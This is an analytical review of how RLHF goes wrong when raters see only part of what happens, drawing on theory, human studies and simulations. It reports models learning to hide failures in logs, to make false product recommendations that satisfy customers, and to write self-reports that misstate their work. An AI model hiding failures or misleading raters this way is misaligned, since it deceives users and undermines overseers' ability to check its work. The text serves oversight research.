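Let q be the probability the rater gives to an empty log concealing a failure. Training favours hiding whenever q is below 0.5, because the rating for hiding, 2 − 2q, is then higher than the rating of 1 for showing. If q is 0.25, the rater gives hiding 1.5, although it is worth nothing. This is deceptive inflation, since the rater overestimates hiding by 1.5 on average and does not overestimate showing.

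A moderately suspicious rater still rewards hiding, because training favours honesty only when the rater's suspicion exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the loss from an open failure divided by the loss from a hidden one, here 2/4, and it doesn't depend on the chance of success. If a hidden failure is only slightly worse than an open one, the rater has to be almost certain that something is wrong before training favours honesty. In a similar example from Lang and colleagues, the loss is 5 for an open failure and 6 for a hidden one, so training favours hiding until the rater is more than 83% sure. In small simulations, the agent's behaviour switched exactly at the calculated threshold.

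Making raters more suspicious does not always help. In another example from the paper, the agent installs a package that leaves no message when the installation succeeds, so an empty log could mean either success or no attempt. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success, but the user would rather not have the extra output. The agent should install the package with the normal log. But if the installation works half the time and the long log lowers the reward by 1, RLHF does not lead to that behaviour, however likely the rater thinks it is that an empty log means success. When the rater puts that likelihood above 30%, the agent learns to skip the installation, since an empty log earns credit without the risk of a visible failure. Below 30%, it learns to produce the long log, which is overjustification.

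In a case like this, a developer would do better to change the log than the rater's attitude. One short line confirming each success would remove the ambiguity.

### Why it only sometimes helps to know what raters believe

Perhaps the developer could correct for the rater's beliefs instead. If a rater approves of the robot hand because they think it is holding the ball, the approval is good evidence that they want it to grasp the ball, so training could reward grasping instead of what the hand really did. Lang and colleagues asked how well this would work if the developer knew the rater's beliefs exactly and had unlimited comparisons.

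Even then, the rater's choices may not be enough to determine the true values. Suppose that, in the installation example, a success looks the same in the log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, and that the rater considers the two equally likely. The true value of a success is 4 in both cases. But the rater would make the same choices if a success were worth 0 when errors were visible and 8 when they were hidden, because the average is still 4. A developer who inferred 0 and 8 would train the agent to hide errors, despite having modelled the rater perfectly.

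In general, the rater's choices determine the true values up to a constant and what Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity, ker B ∩ im Γ. The set ker B contains every change to the values that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, whichever log the rater sees, and im Γ contains every change that could come from assigning rewards to individual situations. If only zero belongs to both sets, the choices determine everything that matters about the values, and small errors in what the developer assumes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Otherwise, more ratings of the same kind will never remove the ambiguity. In one of their mathematical examples, some of the value functions that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

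A proof-of-concept study simulated four cases where ordinary RLHF goes wrong and compared it with a version that took the rater's beliefs into account.

| Task | What the rater thinks of an empty log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can hide errors; 50% chance of success | 50% likely to be a hidden failure | Hides failures | Hides failures |
| Agent can hide errors; 10% chance of success | 90% likely to be a hidden failure | Tries openly, though it isn't worth trying | Doesn't try (best) |
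| Success leaves no message; 50% chance of success | 90% likely to be a quiet success | Skips the installation | Installs with the normal log (best) |
| Success leaves no message; 50% chance of success | 10% likely to be a quiet success | Installs with the long log | Installs with the normal log (best) |

Modelling the rater's belief fixed three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attributed the success in one of them, the case with the 10% chance of success, to luck, because ambiguity remained there too. The problems were also tiny, and the rater was simulated, with beliefs the researchers had chosen.

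Nobody could write down a real person's beliefs about every possible history of a long task. Lang and Forré therefore suggest describing beliefs in terms of features, such as "the ball is in the hand" or "the tests passed", and how strongly the rater thinks each is present. They prove that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about the available observations vary enough to separate all the combinations of features that can occur. Because nobody has a list of the features a rater uses, they propose approximating them with the internal representations of a large AI model, though they describe this proposal as preliminary.

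### How realistic the assumptions are

The theory assumes that raters' beliefs stay fixed, that raters can't question the agent, and that they never find out what really happened. Each of these assumptions is false to some extent, which could make the problem better or worse.

If raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear. In the installation example, a rater who knew that the agent always tries and always hides failures would set q to 1 and rate hiding at 0, its true value. Continuing feedback could move raters toward this knowledge, but only if somebody investigates a sample of empty logs and tells them the results, because raters can't learn what happened from empty logs alone. The training data would also have to exclude ratings made under the old beliefs.

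*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people with different beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. So a developer can influence ratings through what it tells raters about the agent. This is useful if the information is accurate, but simply telling raters to be suspicious may lead to overjustification.

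A rater could also ask the agent whether the installation failed. Lang and colleagues think such questions would help by bringing the rater closer to seeing everything. But training can also push the agent's answers towards whatever raters like to hear. A developer could instead try to read the agent's information from its internal workings, but Lang and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem. Their theory leaves out agents that describe their own work to the rater, which real agents do constantly, so it is probably too optimistic on this point.

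The most promising solution is to collect feedback later, when the rater may have discovered what the model did. A user who tries to open a program the next day, for example, will find out that the model never installed it. *RLHS* (2025) proposes basing feedback on this kind of hindsight, which works only if the consequences eventually reach the rater.

The theory also assumes that the rater calculates averages perfectly. Real people don't, and Lang and colleagues consider this assumption generous to RLHF. Another assumption is unfavourable to RLHF, because the agent in the theory finds the policy with the highest possible rating, while real training stops earlier and penalises drift from the starting model. The theory is best read as describing which direction training pushes a model, and experiments are needed to find out how far a real model moves.

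Developers can also pay for some ratings made with complete information. A rater who spends a day checking one agent's work against the actual state of the computer costs far more than one who skims 50 logs, but can detect failures that the logs don't show. Lang and colleagues mention mixing these expensive ratings with cheap ones. For oversight, this seems a better use of money than buying more cheap ratings, at least where success and failure look the same in the log.

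### An influential experiment and its problems

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. They asked people to judge whether small language models' answers were correct, before and after training the models with RLHF. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to check an answer to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. Reading the whole passage in that time would have meant reading over 1,200 words a minute. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own examples. In both tasks, the raters didn't have time to look at all the evidence available to them.

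After RLHF, people approved more answers although the models had barely improved. Most worryingly, they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers as correct. This false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in the reading task with a reward model built for that task, from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. The paper's summary gives the increases as 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming, but these are percentage points, and the relative increases are around 60%. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the change, since people used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

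Later work has seriously weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward model never received the passage in the reading task. It was given only the question, the two possible answers and the language model's argument, so it couldn't reward correctness directly. The language model itself received passages cut so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from them. In the programming task, around a third of the problem descriptions were also cut off.

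The critics repeated the training for only one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, used a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned very little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not rerun the part with human raters or retrain the programming model.

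Wen's team told the critics that it had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators don't see everything either. That is true of many rating jobs, but the original paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention these limits. A competent developer would normally make sure a model can read the passage it has to answer questions about. The original percentages therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

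However, the critique fits the theory fairly well. When the passage was missing, the model could earn reward only by sounding right. Once the model and the reward model could both see the passage, being right earned more reward than just sounding right. The critics gave both models the passage at once, so their result can't establish how much of the improvement came from the better-informed reward model. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that Wen and colleagues measured how strong that incentive is in normal training.

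More recent evidence from *Machine Bullshit* (2025) points in the same direction. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, while misleading language became more common. On a test of political neutrality, vague and evasive wording rose by about 10% and unverified claims by about 4%. This shows that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls, but not that missing information was the cause.

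### Whether people notice errors in an agent's work

Several studies from 2026 suggest that showing raters the full record of what the model did reduces their mistakes less than one would hope.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, and participants could read and run the code, question the agent and reread the requirements. They still fixed only 28% of the silent defects in the first round. In the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out, they fixed 51%. The improvement is some evidence that raters can learn from later discoveries, although practice may explain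 part of it.

Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect. Their average confidence was nearly the same for defects they had fixed, so asking raters how sure they were would not have identified the bad reviews. Asking how thoroughly they had checked worked a little better, with an average rating of 4.1 for defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed. The time they spent was a much better indicator, at 10.8 minutes for defects they caught and 5.8 for those they missed.

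A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious error, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so the finding needs to be replicated. It suggests that people may check an agent's work less carefully the longer the agent goes without an obvious mistake, which would be a particular problem with good agents.

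Advanced programmers also fixed more silent defects than beginners (57% compared with 17%), while experience with AI agents made no difference. Everyone had access to the same code, so the beginners often failed because they lacked skill, not because they couldn't see what the model had done.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of people checking an agent that browses the web. In the first study, participants could watch the agent work and read a step-by-step record with screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts at it ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent had made up an estimate for a child's ticket because it couldn't find the price, and only three of those participants noticed.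 Another participant ordered a pizza and read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart, when the cart contained only two.

In the pizza case the log was false, so a rater who read every line would still have been wrong. A record that the agent writes about its own work is weaker evidence than one the browser or operating system produces automatically, and raters need to know which they are reading.

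The researchers then tried clearer ways of presenting the record. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people spotted only 39% of wrong answers, often explaining that the process looked reasonable. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they spotted 65%, though the tasks differed between designs and may not have been equally hard. The final study compared a more polished version of the list with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. This may be partly because the new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if it hadn't.

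These tasks were short compared with what agents now do. *Transect* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, describes transcripts of hundreds of pages and an evaluation in which agents produced almost 13 million tokens. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours to read all of that output. The institute's software uses language models to divide a transcript into phases and label events, and it links each label to the passage behind it so that a person can check it. The developers warn that analysts can get different results depending on how they use the AI assistant, which makes their conclusions harder for others to reproduce. A reviewer who reads only the summary also has partial observability, because they see only what the AI assistant included.

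AI systems already do much of the reviewing in software development. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 code changes proposed by AI agents in popular open-source projects. About 13,000 had a recorded review, and AI agents alone reviewed 59% of those. Humans probably check more changes than these figures suggest, because maintainers may look at a change without leaving a comment.

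However, people don't approve everything agents write. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code. This could mean that they paid closer attention or that the code had more problems. Projects adopted 56.5% of the changes human reviewers suggested, compared with 16.6% of those AI reviewers suggested, so human reviewers still seem to contribute something that AI reviewers don't.

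## When raters do not know the user or what happened afterwards

Even a complete record of a model's work does not tell raters about the person who will act on it. For example, a rater can read all of an answer about dieting without learning that the person who asked is recovering from an eating disorder, or that she relapsed a month later.

### One answer, several users

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a safety rating changes when the rater learns who the user is. The study used Reddit posts to produce 48 questions that anyone might ask about health or money, such as how to lose weight without going to a gym. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them with no information about the user.

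The researchers also hired people who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile listed 14 facts, including age, income, debts, health and family. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a chronic illness, no savings and few friends. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), both with and without a client's profile. It had to consider how likely harm was, how serious it would be and how well the answer guarded against it.

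| Advice | Model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Finance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Health | GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 on average, which means "safe" on this scale. For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Scores rose slightly for clients with low vulnerability, so the ratings made without a profile were roughly right for someone with decent health, some money and people to help them.

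One of the invented clients is a 17-year-old who recently returned to a healthy weight after anorexia. When asked how to lose weight without gyms or expensive diet plans, the model recommended weighing yourself once or twice a week, measuring your waist and eating less if the numbers didn't change. It mentioned people with a history of disordered eating only at the end. Many adults could follow this advice safely, but it could easily contribute to her relapse.

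The researchers' other detailed example is less convincing. A delivery driver with no savings and $3,500 of credit card debt asked what to do with a small inheritance. The model suggested putting it in a savings account while deciding. Kempermann and colleagues call this financially damaging, because the credit card charges far more interest than savings earn. But the next step the model suggested was paying off any debt charging more than about 7–8%. A human financial adviser might well have rated this answer higher than the judge did.

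Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the judge against human experts, which they call a fundamental limitation. Without that check, nobody can tell whether a doctor would also call a score of 3 somewhat unsafe, whether the true drop is two points or half a point, or which of the three models gives the safest advice. The researchers find it somewhat reassuring that the same pattern appeared across models and subjects. However, one judge with one set of instructions produced all the scores, so a bias in the judge would also have appeared across models and subjects.

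The judge's instructions may account for part of the drop. When the judge had a profile, it could score one point lower than its other rules implied if the user was highly vulnerable, and one point higher if the user had low vulnerability. This rule could therefore account for up to half of the two-point drop. The diet plan is still unlikely to be as safe for the 17-year-old as for the average adult, so the direction of the effect is much more credible than its size.

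Real users often mention some of their circumstances, so the researchers repeated the experiment with one, three or five facts from the profile added to each question. In one version they added the facts that professionals considered most relevant, and in another the facts that regular users of language models said they would be most likely to mention. The choice of version made little difference because the two groups mostly named the same facts. With five facts in the question, average scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4. The gap between ratings with and without the full profile shrank from roughly two points to 0.7–0.9 for financial advice and 1.3–1.4 for health advice.

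The remaining gap of about one point could mean that the other nine facts matter, or that the models used the five they had poorly. But the gap is also about as large as the deduction the judge could make for vulnerability, so this experiment is weak evidence that users can't close it by saying more about themselves.

### What the model could have known

One objection to these ratings is that the judge knew more than the model did. It seems unfair to give the diet plan a 2 because of the user's anorexia when the model was never told about it.

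The objection is right about blame, but a rating can also measure the risk to the person who follows the advice, and the 17-year-old faces the same risk whether or not the model had been told about her illness. Training on such ratings can teach a model which answer does best across everyone who asks, though it can't teach the model to recognise her from a question that anyone might have typed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 20 people who ask the diet question has had an eating disorder, and that a ready-made plan would push them into a relapse. If the plan is worth −30 to them and 1 to everyone else, its average value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30, or −0.55. A reply that first asks about medical history is slightly annoying, so it is worth 0.8 to everyone. A context-blind rater who pictures a typical user prefers the plan. Context-aware raters can show that asking is better, but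 only if they record how serious the harm would be. If they only choose the better answer for each user, they will still choose the plan for 19 out of 20 users.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, largely avoided the objection by giving an AI judge only facts that users had already told ChatGPT. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. In 5,657 of these, the user had revealed something relevant in an earlier conversation, such as a chronic illness. The judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) rated these 5,657 conversations with and without that information, using the scale from *Safe for Whom?*.

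Depending on the country, the judge rated 26% to 38% of these conversations as high-risk (3 or lower) without information about the user, and 43% to 52% with it. About one in four conversations that had looked acceptable were high-risk for the person who had asked. The increase was largest for fitness and lifestyle advice, at 26 to 30 percentage points. Fasting or lifting heavy weights is fine for most people, but it can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a recent operation.

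This is much better evidence about real use, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The histories go back to December 2022, when ChatGPT could not remember earlier conversations, so in some cases the model had no way of knowing what the user had said in them. The same rule also allowed the judge to take off a point for vulnerable users. Scores fell about three times as often as they rose, so random noise can't be the whole explanation, but that rule may have contributed.

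One author read 128 of the conversations that the judge rated high-risk without a profile and found a concrete problem in every one. This supports those ratings, but it doesn't test the ratings made with profiles or show how many dangerous answers the judge missed. The study also had no information about whether anyone came to harm.

The share of high-risk health conversations also rose with each model from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, in all four countries, even without user profiles. The newest model, GPT-5.2, did better in India and Nigeria. Some of the rise may come from the scoring method, since each conversation received the score of its worst answer and newer models may encourage longer conversations. Still, there is no sign that three years of updates made this kind of advice safer, which bears on whether continuing feedback helps.

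### Informing the rater, informing the model, or asking

A developer can give the missing facts to the rater, give them to the model, or train the model to ask for them. Giving the facts only to the rater may help surprisingly little.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, took 1,881 questions from popular tests of language models. Each question needed more context, so they had language models write up to ten follow-up questions with possible answers. For example, someone who asks whether coffee is good for you might have high blood pressure. Human raters and AI judges then compared answers from three pairs of models under three conditions: nobody had the context, only the raters and judges had it, or the models had it too.

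The table gives the first model's lead over the second, in percentage points of questions won.

| Models | Rated by | No context | Only raters informed | Raters and models informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | −9 | −10 | +20 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | AI judges | −14 | +8 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | +21 | +9 | +31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | AI judges | 0 | −10 | +51 |
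| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | −15 | −13 | +15 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | AI judges | +16 | −6 | +28 |

When only the raters had the context, people preferred the same model as before in all three pairs. When the models had it too, the winner changed in two. This makes sense, because if both answers ignore the user's blood pressure, knowing about it doesn't help much in choosing between them. The human results rest on fewer than 100 questions per comparison, so the smaller leads could easily be chance. AI judges reacted more strongly to the context, perhaps because they checked each answer against the list of facts more systematically.

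A developer choosing between two models should give both the models and the raters the kind of context the models will have in use. A comparison without context favours the model whose default answer suits the user a rater imagines, and it may not identify the model that adapts better to context.

Context also changed how raters decided. In their explanations, both people and AI judges mentioned style, length and similar qualities less often, and relevance and correctness more often. Human raters also agreed slightly more. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the average share of the three raters who chose the most popular option, which rose from 66–71% without context to 74–76% when everyone had it. But three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75% on this measure, or about 63% if they also picked a tie as often as either answer. Context evidently helps raters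 most when one answer fits more of the user's circumstances than the other. On those questions, agreement was clearly higher, at 77–83%.

Giving a model information about the user does not guarantee a safe answer. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tested 18 language models on more than 1,900 requests paired with user profiles, and their average score for user-specific safety was only 18.6%. Those models are now old, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a similar problem in the recent conversations they studied. Users had usually already mentioned the ulcer, the surgery or the suicidal thoughts that made an answer dangerous, and ChatGPT adapted its tone and content to them without adding a warning or suggesting a doctor.

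Raters who can't see what a model remembers about a user may help train it to leave out warnings the user needs. If the model remembers that someone has an ulcer but the rater sees only a request for a fasting plan, a warning about ulcers looks irrelevant, and the rater will tend to prefer the answer without it. A developer who gives a model a memory therefore needs to show raters what the model remembered.

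Showing raters the user's medical history reduces the user's privacy, because somebody has to collect and read it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire after a while or remain under the user's control. A profile that never leaves the device protects privacy best, but hired raters can't see it.

Asking the user avoids the need for a stored profile. But a clarifying question looks worse than a complete answer to anyone who sees only one turn of the conversation. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) let the conversation run for another turn before comparing the results. If someone asks about "football", the model might ask which sport they mean. A simulated user replies, the model answers, and the question gets credit if that answer is the one the user wanted.

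The researchers scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well its answers matched the correct answers for every possible meaning of a question. A version of Llama 3 that always asked a question first scored 31.5 before preference training. It scored 30.9 when trained with an ordinary reward model, which had learned from ratings of single turns, and 36.5 when trained on comparisons made after the next turn. The second method also gave the best overall results for Llama 2 and Gemma.

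This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of waiting one turn, because the simulated users knew the correct answers and the ordinary reward model did not. The experiment also covered only short factual questions. The models learned to ask better questions, but teaching them when to ask was harder. When Llama 2 was free to choose, it asked a question 56% of the time. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, barely better than the 52.1% expected from asking at random. Timing matters because a worried parent who will happily answer one question about a child's age won't put up with a chatbot that asks questions about everything.

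### Why a prediction makes a poor rating

Waiting one turn gives the rater a little hindsight. Normally a rater judges advice before anyone has followed it, and so has to predict how it will turn out. *RLHS* distinguishes the value that a user expects after talking to a model, called the foresight value, from the hindsight value, which depends on the outcome. In simplified form:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s, a)

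hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s, a)

Here s is a possible state of the world, a is what the user does after the conversation, and U(s, a) is how well that works out for the user. b(s) is how likely the user thinks s is after reading the model's answer. P(s) is the probability of s according to a source the answer can't influence, such as a separate simulation. If someone checks which state is true, P(s) is 1 for that state and 0 for every other.

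A model can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to do something better. It can raise the foresight value in the same way, or by making the user more optimistic, which changes only b(s).

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in the shop has it. A suitable television is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot is honest, the customer leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it falsely recommends one of the three and the customer is 95% convinced that it is suitable, the foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1), or 0.90, while the hindsight value is −1. A developer who collects ratings at the end of the conversation will therefore reward the false recommendation over the honest answer.

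The customer in this example can see everything the chatbot did and is mistaken only about the television. A full log would therefore not help the customer, although it would help a rater who didn't know an installation had failed.

### The shopping experiment

*RLHS* tested this idea in a simulated online shop with ten kinds of product. The chatbot saw the prices and eight features of three products, with some features marked as unspecified. The customer needed one particular feature and had to ask the chatbot which products had it.

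The researchers measured the true utility of each visit. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,438 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,010 would score 0.70.

Two small language models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, served as chatbots. A larger one, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose which of two shops had given better service, so all the training feedback came from an AI judge. There were 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. The simulated customer gave immediate feedback by choosing straight after the conversations, and hindsight feedback by choosing after it found out whether the product it had bought had the required feature.

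The results for Llama 2 follow, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, and DPO stands for direct preference optimisation.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

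As training with immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. By the end of PPO training, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, although at least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable, since no other result scores below zero. These customers would have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight feedback raised utility to 0.18, which is positive but still modest for a chatbot that had the correct product information. Satisfaction and utility also diverged in simulations of restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses.

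The researchers then tested two versions of Llama 3 on 200people, who each made one shopping decision with a required feature in mind. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and they could return it. Everyone then rated the chatbot a second time.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
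|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were practically identical. A developer running an ordinary satisfaction survey would have concluded that the chatbots were equally good, although one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Among users of that chatbot, the first rating had no significant correlation with true utility.

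This is strong evidence that people can fail to detect bad advice when they rate it, but weaker evidence about how often that happens in real shops, because participants were spending imaginary money on products they didn't need and the chatbot's replies were written in advance. The models were also much less capable than current ones. The researchers checked their AI judge against people in ten scenarios, and it matched the majority every time. This is only limited evidence that the judge is accurate, because one that agreed with people just 74% of the time would still match them in all ten scenarios about once in 20 attempts.

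### When the simulator is wrong

Letting people act on bad advice to collect better ratings would often be unethical, so simulated outcomes are an attractive alternative. *RLHS* makes the strong claim that simulated outcomes reduce misalignment even when they come from the chatbot's own model of the world. The argument is that the chatbot's answer can't affect errors in the simulation, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for misleading anyone about them.

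In one test, the researchers replaced the large simulator with Llama 2 7B, the same small model they were training. With PPO, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. But this outcome was easy to simulate, because it depended on whether a product had a listed feature. Simulating what happens to a feverish child after three days at home requires most of the medical knowledge the rater lacked.

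The mathematical result in the paper doesn't cover a faulty simulator either. It assumes that the rater sees what really happens for N steps and asks how much the unseen future could matter. If each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the difference between two outcomes can change by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. Longer hindsight therefore brings ratings closer to the truth, if the steps the rater sees are accurate.

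A biased simulator can reward bad advice even if nobody is misled about anything else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that taking a feverish child for a malaria test means a loss of 2 to the family in time and money, while waiting means a loss of 50 if the child has malaria and none otherwise. Where 20% of such children have malaria, the average loss from waiting is 10, so the model should recommend the test. A simulator that estimates the risk at 1% will calculate an average loss of only 0.5 and reward the advice to wait.

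The claim is therefore half right, because simulated outcomes remove the reward for making users too optimistic but replace the user's mistakes with the simulator's. They remove that reward only if the simulator predicts outcomes without relying on what the chatbot said. If the simulator reads the conversation and treats the chatbot's false claim that the television has 8K resolution as true, the chatbot can earn a reward by lying, just as it could with the customer.

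An outcome can also be accurate without showing what the alternatives were. In one example from the paper, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that the $950 model was the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. Its racks were adjustable, so the outcome did not reveal the cheaper option. Similarly, someone who recovers after taking an unnecessary medicine never sees what would have happened without it.

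### Collecting real outcomes

Real outcomes are easiest to collect when they arrive quickly and the developer can link them to a particular answer. A shop knows which products customers return. A coding assistant can check the next day whether the program it wrote still runs, and a travel assistant can check with the airline whether a booking exists. None of this evidence depends on the user's impression of the conversation.

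The user's next message is often the earliest sign of a bad outcome. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a way to train on these messages. If a user replies that they had asked for only a yes or no, the model recalculates how likely each word of its earlier answer would have been if it had seen that complaint first. Words that become less likely probably contributed to the problem, and training discourages them. This method needs no rater, but it works only for problems that the user notices before leaving.

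Medical and financial harm often takes time to appear, and may affect someone who never used the chatbot. In one conversation that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease. The parent might have been satisfied with that answer for months.

It is also hard to tell whether advice caused an outcome. Most feverish children recover whatever a chatbot tells their parents, so a single recovery is almost no evidence that the advice was good. Developers can get around this by running an A/B test and following up with both groups. If bad advice raised the share of children who needed hospital treatment from 1% to 2%, a developer would need to follow up with roughly 2,400 families per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for a company with hundreds of millions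 of users, though families with the worst experiences may be the least likely to reply.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compare this kind of monitoring with pharmacovigilance, the mandatory tracking of medicines after approval, and suggest that donated conversations could provide a start. But these conversations don't show what happened afterwards, so somebody would have to contact the donors again and ask.

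Even then, the model needs time to change. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the term "correction lag" for the time between when a system receives feedback and when it stops making the mistake, and points out that any method based on retraining has a significant lag. The total delay also includes the wait for the outcome. If a harm takes three months to appear and the developer releases a new version every three to six weeks, as Meta did with its character models, the feedback will concern a model that the developer has already replaced two to four times.

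Outcomes that developers learn about late are still useful as test cases. A developer who learns that a child became seriously ill after bad advice can put the parent's original question to the current model and see whether it gives the same advice. The developer can also show the old answer to raters who don't know what happened to the child. If they approve of it, raters are probably still giving similar advice good ratings.

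## What disagreement between raters means

Suppose five raters compare the two fever answers, and three choose the advice to stay at home while two choose the clinic. A majority vote would label the advice to stay at home as better, and an agreement statistic would show that the raters were divided. Neither result would show why they disagreed, which the developer needs to know to respond sensibly.

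Raters may disagree for at least five reasons. One may have made an error, such as misreading "three days" as "three weeks". One may have no view about fevers, which survey researchers call a non-attitude, and have picked the answer on the left because the task required a choice. Two raters may read the word "helpful" differently, one looking for reassurance and the other for clear instructions. They may have different values, so that one minds a wasted trip to the clinic more than a small risk to the child. Or they may assume different things about the context, such as whether the family lives in Oslo or Kisumu.

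| Source of disagreement | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Ask the rater to look again and see whether they recognise a mistake | Improve the instructions or the screen, or collect more ratings |
| Non-attitude | Repeat the question later, and offer a "no preference" option | Leave the answer out |
| Different readings of a word | Replace the word with more specific questions | Rewrite the question |
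| Different knowledge or assumptions | Give everyone the same facts about the user and the place | Supply the facts, or ask someone who knows them |
| Different values | See whether the disagreement survives the other four tests | Record both views and choose between them openly |

Differences in values come last because no single test identifies them. Two people disagree about values only if they have read the answers properly, hold stable views, understand the question the same way and are picturing the same family. Researchers often skip these checks and treat any disagreement that looks reasonable as a difference in values.

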